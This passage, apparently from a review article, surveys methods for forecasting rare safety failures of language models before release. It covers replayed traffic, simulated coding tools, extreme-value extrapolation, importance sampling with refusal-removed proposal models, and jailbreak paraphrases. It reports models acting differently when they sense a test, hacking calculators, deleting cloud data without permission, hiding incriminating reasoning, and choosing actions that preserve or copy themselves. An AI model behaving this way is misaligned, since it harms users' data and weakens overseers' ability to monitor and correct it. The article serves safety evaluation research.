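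Changes in use may still matter more for other releases. These models were all chatbots from the same series with similar features, whereas a new tool could bring in queries that old conversations don't contain. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. The team had drawn prefixes from a long period to smooth out this variation, but now thinks the most recent conversations might have worked better. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these weeks, so users didn't cause all of the variation.

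For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic through GPT-5.5 to measure the error due to the simulated system. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To forecast changes, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, with one of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. It forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and a similar relative fall in bad responses on mental health. The comparison showed no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new failure type.

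OpenAI could not say how accurate its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 had been, because it had since changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison. The method differs from an ordinary test in its fifth step, which checks forecasts against real use, and OpenAI had to skip that step at the first release after the paper.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Models can often recognise a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Replayed conversations should reduce evaluation awareness because they contain real users' messages. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways, two of which rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

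| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |
| The reasoning considers how others grade or oversee the model | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

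The second copy of GPT-5.2 labeled real and replayed conversations as tests at nearly the same rate, so its labels were almost useless for telling the two kinds of conversation apart. Conventional tests were recognizable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

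By all three measures, signs of awareness were slightly rarer in the replay than in real use. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* thinks the difference arises because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly.

In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but a new model has to continue an older model's and might notice that the earlier answers don't sound like its own. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring, because when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being in an evaluation in its reasoning 2.7 times per 100,000 answers, compared with 2.2 in real use. Neither figure includes suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

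### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be dangerous because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results. This model could see the original conversation and reuse results when the new model made the same call. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. When a command needed only the local files, it could run the command on the copy and return the real output.

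To check how realistic the simulations were, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the simulated ending was mistaken for the real one 11.6% of the time. With everything available, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. These tests used about 120,000 tasks by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new model.

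The result may not hold for every new model. The original conversation is most useful when the new model works much as the old one did. If the new model takes an unusual route, the simulator has to invent more, so the simulation could be least reliable for the behaviour that a tester most wants to see. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the simulated ending won only 42% of the time, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

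OpenAI still got a useful warning from that simulation. In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When employees used the model, OpenAI's monitoring showed an increase of similar size. The two findings are not fully independent, because some of the prefixes came from employees' work with a nearly finished version of the same model.

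OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of its next flagship model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the judge read in the GPT-5.6 simulation. If the judge also read Astra's chain of thought, some of the drop in flags may be because Astra's reasoning revealed less. Even if a kind of failure never occurred in 54,000 tasks, its rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000.

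### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in real traffic.

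The forecasts from WildChat were surprisingly good given the age of the data. In the main paper, which covers three of the models, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would fail less often, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. However, some errors were much larger than the average, and the range that contains 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts extends to errors of about a factor of 11.

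WildChat works much less well for failures involving tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. For the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour. A few near-zero counts may have inflated it, since dividing by a very small rate gives a very large ratio.

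Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. Most of the increase came from forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where the judge needs to see doubts that appear only in the chain of thought.

The researchers also ran 10,000 WildChat queries through 15 models from four companies and ranked the models by how often a judge saw any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or because Petri's overall scores largely reflect ordinary faults such as poor refusals and made-up facts. In either case, 10,000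 queries are far too few to search for one particular rare failure.

### One failure in 10 million conversations

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. As calculated earlier, a test of that size has a 9.5% chance of including at least one such failure. If one did appear, the audit would most likely have only that single case, and it is assumed to be reliable only with ten or more. The detection threshold is based on 20 expected cases, which would require simulating 200 million conversations.

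ChatGPT receives 200 million messages in less than two hours, though OpenAI could replay only those from users who have agreed. At the earlier estimate of one cent per short exchange, generating 200 million answers alone would cost about $2 million, and real conversations are often longer. The judge would then have to read every answer.

More computing can't reveal failures triggered by queries that users haven't made yet. When a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, users will make requests that aren't in the old logs. For failures that existing queries can trigger, Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimate for the resulting bias.

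## Can a small test forecast a large deployment's worst queries?

Plain sampling and replayed traffic can count a failure only after it has happened. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to learn from a test with no failures. Two queries may both get safe answers even though the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on the first and one in a trillion on the second. A tester who measures these chances, called elicitation probabilities, for a few hundred queries can see how fast the highest ones rise as more queries are included, and extrapolate to a much larger number of queries.

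### From ten queries to a straight line

1. The tester draws queries from the distribution expected in use and measures the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Each p becomes an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. The score has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn through the scores can approach a probability of 1 but never pass it.
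3. The tester keeps the ten highest scores and estimates, for each, the share of all queries that would score higher. This share is the survival probability, S(ψ). In a test of 1,000 queries, it is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
4. Ordinary least squares fits the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b to these ten points.
5. For a deployment of n queries, the tester finds the score at which the line gives S = 1/n and converts it back into a probability.

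Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% reach 10⁻⁴. Between these two points, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If a straight line through them continues to hold, every further tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by 1.5 again.

| Number of queries | −log p | Probability that the worst query fails |
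|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7 × 10⁻² |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5 × 10⁻² |

If the tester had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, all the answers would almost certainly have been safe. But the forecast gives the worst of 100,000 queries a failure probability of nearly 2%.

### Why expect a straight line?

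Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest of many random values. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, covers the highest of n independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit must belong to one of three families, one of which is the Gumbel family. The probability that a Gumbel variable exceeds x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ and β set its location and scale. For large x, the inner exponential is tiny, so this probability is almost equal to e^(−(x−μ)/β), and its logarithm is close to −(x−μ)/β, a straight line in x.

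The theorem doesn't determine which of the three families applies to language models. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's average −log p on correct text falls as a power of the amount of compute used. Searching more queries for the highest p is also a kind of optimisation, so the lowest −log p found might fall as a power of the number of queries. That would produce the constant division by 1.5 in the example. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that any particular model follows the Gumbel.

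Even for a distribution in the Gumbel family, a plot of the logarithm of survival probability against score may not stay straight for long. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the normal distribution belongs to this family, although its curve bends downwards throughout. A line fitted to that curve between one in 100 and one in 1,000 would overestimate the score at one in a million.

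### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The first is the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, as in the table above. It measures how well the best jailbreak will work.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries that fail more often than a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the tester finds where the line crosses that threshold and reads off how rare such a query is. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would fail more than 10% of the time.

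Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure across all n queries. Jones and colleagues forecast it by simulating a deployment with randomly drawn queries. They use measured probabilities for the common queries and the line for those rarer than anything in the test. In the example, the average failure rate is about 1.3 in a million. A deployment of 100,000 queries has a 12% chance of at least one failure, seven times the risk from its worst query alone, because the risks from many moderately risky queries add up.

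### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the fitted line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of the top ten. The errors below are average distances between forecast and outcome in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

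| Forecast | Probability measured | Error, fitted line | Error, log-normal | Underestimates, line | Underestimates, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst query, misuse | One fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | One keyword in that sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | One fixed harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Worst query, misaligned choices | One multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 | 24% | about 90% |
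| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | One multiple-choice answer | 1.0 | 4.1 | – | – |

The fitted line did better than the log-normal baseline in every row, most clearly for behaviour frequency. It also made far fewer underestimates, which are the dangerous kind of error. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and a third of its worst-query forecasts for misuse were still too low.

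Individual errors varied widely around that average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten of the outcome. If this share covers the same forecasts as the average, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the error from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues also give a headline figure of 86% within a factor of ten for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

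The misaligned choices came from a separate experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medicine. Under each prompt, the model chose between two actions, one of which gave it more power, kept it running or copied its data elsewhere. The errors in the table are small partly because they include easy cases, where a test prompt had already produced the bad choice. When no test prompt had made the bad choice more than 50% likely, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on averages and similar summaries over ten questions.

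### Stand-ins for harmful answers

Most of the misuse results measure the probability that a model produces one particular sentence, or one keyword given the words before it in the sentence, rather than how often the model gives a harmful answer. A developer can calculate either probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass, without sampling any answers. However, these probabilities don't include answers that give the same instructions in different words, and the query most likely to produce the chosen sentence may not be the one most likely to produce useful instructions.

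Jones and colleagues checked this with a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used 10,000 queries, sampled 100 to 500 answers to each, and checked every answer for the keyword. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability seen in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3. When the worst query's probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the deployment, their method predicted the increase past 50% three times out of four.

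This is good evidence that the line works for sampled answers, but only for fairly common failures. With 100 answers per query, the lowest nonzero probability a tester can record is 1%. The deployments also stopped at 10,000 queries.

Repeated sampling quickly becomes impractical as failures get rarer. In the worked example, the tenth-highest query fails once in a million answers, so seeing ten failures on it would take about ten million rollouts. The tester also doesn't know beforehand which ten of the 1,000 queries to sample repeatedly. Plain sampling over fresh queries, at the average rate of 1.3 failures in a million, would have a 95% chance of producing a failure within 2.3 million rollouts, so the forecast would need more rollouts than the large test it was supposed to replace.

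The method therefore saves effort only when measuring each query's probability takes little compute. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries clearly outside the top ten and using importance sampling for the rest. Angell and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) both offer their estimators as inputs to such forecasts. The next section explains how Angell and colleagues' estimator works.

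### Choosing between a cheap and an expensive attacker

A forecast can also help a tester decide how to spend a fixed budget. In automated red-teaming, one model writes queries meant to make another misbehave. A cheap model can write many queries for the price of a few from a better model, and the tester wants whichever set will contain the most effective query.

Jones and colleagues compared using Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write queries, assuming that a Sonnet query costs 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku query. They used 100 to 1,000 queries from each model to forecast which would do better with the full budget, for example 50,000 queries from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet. Their forecasts were correct in 63% of 223 combinations of test size, budget and price. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been correct in 54%.

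A gain of nine percentage points is small, and the 223 settings provide less evidence than 223 independent ones would, because they reuse the same two models and the same substances. The forecast was right 79% of the time when the two worst-query risks differed by more than a factor of 100. A wrong choice does the most harm in those cases, so the method may be worth using even though it is often wrong when the risks are close. In one example, Sonnet's line rose faster, yet the forecast correctly favoured ten times as many queries from Haiku.

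The forecasts in this experiment ran slightly too high, and more so the further they extended. Haiku's forecast has to extend to 10 to 100 times as many queries as Sonnet's, so this possible source of error would tend to favour Haiku.

### Why forecasts come out too high or too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces the tendency to overestimate back to the fitting procedure. Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, which appears to be a later version of the same work, divides the forecast error into several parts.

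Part of the bias comes from chance in which queries the test samples. The procedure treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies from test to test and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The tenth-highest score averages one in 105, close to the assumed one in 100. The line is therefore too steep. In the worked example, using these average rarities for the two points lowers the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 0.6%. Other rules for assigning rarities can remove this bias on average, though individual forecasts remain noisy.

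A straight-line forecast will be too high if risk scores rise more and more slowly as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

The most worrying error arises when a rare group of queries behaves differently from all the others. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an unusual jailbreak that nearly always succeeds. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. The line then describes only how ordinary queries behave, and no other method of curve fitting can supply the missing information. The medicine with the misspelt name presents the same problem: if the model gets every other dose right, its answers to those queries can't be used to predict the one it gets wrong.

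Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts for real prompts can be far too low. They took 85,601 messages labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset and scored each by the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size with the largest shortfall, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

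These tests had only 44 prompts, less than half the number in the smallest of Jones and colleagues' experiments, and picking each model's worst deployment size makes the forecasts look less accurate. With 5,000 prompts and a deployment ten times larger, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum examined. For one of these, again based on offensive first words, the forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. For another, the total improbability of a reply's text, it went from too high to too low over the same sizes. According to the ICML paper, overestimation is typical and is the safer direction, but a developer can't count on a given forecast being too high.

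### Longer forecasts and changing queries

Jones and colleagues validated their method over at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to ChatGPT's three billion daily messages would span six and a half orders of magnitude. They say forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems too optimistic, because a small error in the slope affects the forecast more the further it is extrapolated. If the top query in the worked example had a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast share of queries that fail more than 10% of the time would drop from one in 2.6 million to one in 220 million.

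The method also gives a single number with no margin of error. The rule of three gives a bound that holds for any tail shape. A forecast is much more informative about rare queries, but only if the line stays straight over a range where nobody has checked it. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates and refitting the line on real traffic after release, which would shorten the extrapolation.

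Angell and colleagues ran a related check without fitting a line. They measured the failure probability of 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests, then used a random 30% to predict how likely the highest probability among the rest was to exceed various levels. The predictions were close, but the unseen set was only about twice the size of the test set, and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both sets. The result supports using measured probabilities but provides little evidence about extrapolation.

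All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different worst queries. Changing two queries in a million hardly affects an average, but those two may be the worst in the deployment. Wording alone can also greatly change a query's risk. Angell and colleagues found that an ordinary paraphrase of one request for advice on spreading xenophobia raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of giving a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%.

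A developer who can bound the shift between test and deployment queries can allow for it in the forecast. If queries above any given high level of risk are at most ten times as common in use as in the test, Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis suggests forecasting for a deployment ten times larger than the real one. For 100,000 queries in the worked example, this raises the forecast from 1.7% to 6.5%. The factor of ten is hard to justify when attackers are looking for new wordings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour directly instead of extending a line, but it too needs an explicit distribution of prompts.

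### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the line fit it better. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small mock test and a larger mock deployment. They fit the line to the mock test, measure its error on the highest scores in the mock deployment, and adjust the model to reduce that error. They allow only adjustments that lower a query's risk. Without this restriction, the forecasts improved but the model became more dangerous, with the highest probability of a failure on new queries rising from about 11% to over 50%.

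The main language experiment used a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, instructed to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the queries, so a mock test of 44 queries usually contained none and a mock deployment of 891 usually contained some. The training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast afterwards each cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid with rare traps, the training cut the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent simply to score well did about as well.

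Real prompts were harder. In the first runs on toxic WildChat messages, the training broke the models, and most of the replies the researchers inspected consisted of asterisks. Gentler training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

The training needs risk scores for a deployment-sized set of queries, so the developer still has to do that scoring the first time. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the method to be worthwhile when a developer needs many later forecasts from small tests. They tested it only on kinds of query that had appeared in training. A developer with no examples of the rare jailbreak, or of the misspelt medicine, can't use this method to make the model's response to it predictable.

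## How can a rare answer to one query be measured with fewer samples?

Forecasting from a small test requires each query's elicitation probability, which takes many samples to measure directly when failures are rare. A tester with access to the model's internals can instead use importance sampling, which means sampling from an altered version that fails often, then calculating how often the original would have failed.

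### A one-token example

Suppose an answer to a certain query is harmful exactly when it begins with "Sure", and the target model begins that way with probability 10⁻⁴. The tester alters a copy of the model, called the proposal model, so that it begins with "Sure" half the time. About 250 of every 500 answers from the proposal model will be harmful. Each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the proposal model as from the target model, so the tester should count it as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer.

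For k answers x₁, …, xₖ drawn from a proposal model q, the estimated elicitation probability of the target model p is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. In the example, a harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, and 250 of them give an estimate of 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or 10⁻⁴.

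The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful answer that the target model can. The proposal model gives answer x with probability q(x), and multiplying by p(x)/q(x) converts this to p(x), the target model's probability of giving x.

The number of harmful answers among the 500 has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 11, which is 4.5% of the expected 250. Plain sampling needs 500 observed failures for the same precision, which takes 5 million rollouts at a rate of 10⁻⁴, or 10,000 times as many as importance sampling.

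The judge's mistakes can still distort the estimate. An answer that doesn't begin with "Sure" has a weight of about 2, because the target model almost always gives such an answer and the proposal model does so half the time. If the judge wrongly flags one of these answers, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true rate. The tester should recheck flagged answers with large weights first.

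### Why long answers lose most of the saving

The one-token example doesn't require sampling, since the model's output already includes the probability of "Sure". But real answers can be hundreds of tokens long, and the harmful ones take too many forms to list. The weight of a long answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences between the two models compound into large differences between weights.

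The table shows the effect on 200-token answers. As before, the target model fails with probability 10⁻⁴ and the proposal model fails half the time. Each token's ratio varies independently among harmful answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratio's natural logarithm. The relative error with k samples is then √((2e^(200σ²) − 1)/k).

| Variation per token (σ) | Relative error with 500 samples | Saving over plain sampling |
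|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 10,000-fold |
| 0.10 | 17% | 730-fold |
| 0.15 | 60% | 56-fold |
| 0.20 | 350% | 1.7-fold |
| 0.25 | 3,300% | None (54 times worse) |

In the last row, most of the true probability comes from a few answers with very large weights, and a batch of 500 will usually contain none of them. The estimate is then far too low, and the tester can't tell this from the batch.

An ideal proposal model would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target model does when it fails. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so the tester could measure it from a single answer. Building such a model would require already knowing that probability, so in practice the tester looks for a proposal model that fails often but otherwise stays close to the target.

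### Unsafe copies of safe models

Angell and colleagues began by measuring how often models with safety training give harmful answers when asked the same question repeatedly. They drew 10,000 answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT queries, without jailbreaks, and compared the results with a single greedy answer per query.

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
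|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

False alarms could explain part of this increase. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on 63% of the queries. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge makes this error less often. If its false alarms were spread evenly across queries, they could affect at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, though the judge may be less accurate on other models.

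The researchers built a proposal model using activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes and requires no retraining. To find a direction associated with refusing, they ran the target model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between its average activations on the two sets. Partly removing that direction from every layer makes the model refuse less often.

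Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but it moves the proposal model further from the target, which makes the weights more variable. Angell and colleagues reduced this variation in two ways. Mixing draws each token from a weighted average of the steered and original models' probabilities. Switching uses the steered model for the first few tokens and the original model for the rest. Every token after the switch has a ratio of exactly 1, so only the first few tokens affect the weight, even in a long answer.

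The researchers used the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. They sampled answers under many random settings, kept the harmful ones, and weighted each by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the models that produced it. They then selected the setting that gave these answers the highest weighted average log-probability. The search used 10% of the queries, and the researchers applied the resulting proposal model to the whole benchmark.

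With 1,000 samples per query, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues say that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. Under the assumptions of the table of 200-token answers, this reduction corresponds to a σ of about 0.17. They also tested two of the models for flattery and invented facts, using 20 queries for each behavior. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

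The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, where 10,000 plain samples provide little information. If ten of those samples are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Rarer failures often don't appear at all, and the researchers excluded queries with no observed failures.

Some of their estimates are far too small for them to check. For a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimate Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, plain sampling would need about 200 billion rollouts on average to produce one such answer. The true rate may be that low, but the estimate would also be tiny if the proposal model had missed the most likely harmful answers.

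Proposal models can also be made without steering. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which is for models that act as agents, guides the search with a score that gives partial credit to rollouts that don't fail.

### The same request in other words

Even an accurate probability for one query may not apply to a paraphrase of it, as the request for advice on spreading xenophobia showed. Angell and colleagues checked this pattern using 100 StrongREJECT queries, pairing each with the riskiest of 25 paraphrases written by another model, Grok-3.

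With 100 plain samples per wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original queries and to 61% of the riskiest paraphrases. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Picking the riskiest of 25 wordings makes some increase likely, but these increases are large enough to matter. A tester who wants to know whether a request is safe will often learn more from rough estimates for several wordings than from a precise estimate for one.

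### Following a path between two models

Importance sampling fails when a few answers have very large weights. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) describes Logit Path Extrapolation, which uses no weights. The method measures failure rates at several points between an unsafe model and the target model, then extends the trend to the target.

The experiment used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy of it, which lacks the refusal direction. At each token, both models produce logits, the raw scores that determine the probabilities of possible next tokens. The method takes a weighted average of the two sets of logits, with weight α on the original model and 1 − α on the abliterated copy, and samples the next token from the result.

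1. Starting at α = 0.95, the tester lowers α in steps of 0.05 and samples 10 answers at each step, stopping when at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
2. From there, the tester raises α again and samples between 13 and 100 answers at each step, stopping when none of them comply.
3. A straight line is fitted to the logarithm of the compliance rate against α.
4. The value of the line at α = 1 is the estimate for the original model.

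Suppose the blended model complies 40% of the time at α = 0.5, 8% at 0.6 and 1.6% at 0.7. Each increase of 0.1 divides the rate by five, so extrapolating three more increases gives a rate of about 1.3 in 10,000 at α = 1. The procedure takes several hundred rollouts, while plain sampling would need nearly 8,000 on average to find one failure.

However, the estimate can vary considerably by chance when it relies on only a few failures. With 100 answers at α = 0.7, the tester might easily see one failure or three. If the line is fitted to these three points alone, the final estimate is 4 in 100,000 with one failure and 55 in 100,000 with three. Pernice and Aranguri also note that the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may not hold in other settings.

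They measured the saving on a ranking task. From the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, they kept those the model never complied with in 100 rollouts. They then separated the requests that produced at least one compliant answer in 100,000 rollouts from those that produced none. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the first group than to one from the second.

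Plain sampling needed up to 30 times as many rollouts to rank the requests equally well. The estimated rates could still be inaccurate, because multiplying every estimate by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking is enough for a developer who only wants to know which requests need attention, but forecasting failures per day requires accurate rates.

The method also ranked requests better than importance sampling did, but the comparison used the abliterated model directly as the proposal model, without the tuned steering, mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues used to control the importance weights. It therefore doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned.

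### Measuring what fine-tuning changed

A developer who fine-tunes a model to make a failure rarer already has the less safe version from before the training. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how to estimate the failure rates of both versions from one batch of labelled answers.

In their main example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens in the same amount of time whatever the input. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand answers from each version of the model typically contain no failures, so a test of that size can't show whether the training helped.

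The "amplify" step reverses the effect of fine-tuning. For each possible next token, the method calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability, then shifts it in the opposite direction, past the earlier model's value, until failures are common. The parameter α controls this shift, with −1 giving the fine-tuned model, 0 the earlier model, and positive values going beyond the earlier model.

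The "locate" step chooses the value of α at which to measure. The logarithm of the failure rate rises roughly linearly with α, but it flattens once most answers fail. To find a point just before it flattens, the method draws about 128 answers at each value of α and calculates how far their distribution has moved from the earlier model's. This calculation uses only token probabilities, so nobody has to label the answers.

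For the "estimate" step, the tester labels 1,024 new answers at the chosen α. The share that fail gives the height of the line, and the same failures also give its slope. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so

slope of log P = average slope of log p(x) over failing answers x

where p(x) is the probability of answer x and both slopes are with respect to α. The tester can calculate the slope for each sampled failure from the two models' token probabilities.

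In the main example, about 12% of answers (124 of 1,024) failed at α = 4.5. If the slope were 1.8, the earlier model's estimated failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−1.8 × 4.5), or about 4 in 100,000. The fine-tuned model is one more unit away, so its rate would be about 6 in a million.

The researchers compared 41 such estimates with direct counts. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. The lowest rates they could check were a few in 100,000. When they fitted a line to four values of α, as Pernice and Aranguri do, the typical error on the simpler tasks was a factor of 2.1 with the same number of labels.

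The 41 estimates leave out one pair of models. The method gives no estimate when more than half of the labelled batch fails, as happened with this pair. Without this rule, the pair's two estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. The researchers added the rule after making the direct counts for that pair, so the success rate on new cases could be somewhat lower.

ALE reduces the number of labels needed more than the number of rollouts. On 29 estimates for short code expressions, it used 14,300 labelled answers, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling with a labelled search for the best α. Including unlabelled answers, ALE used 50,200, about a tenth fewer than importance sampling. A computer program labelled the answers in these experiments, so the saving in labels would matter more with an expensive judge.

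### When the altered model fails differently

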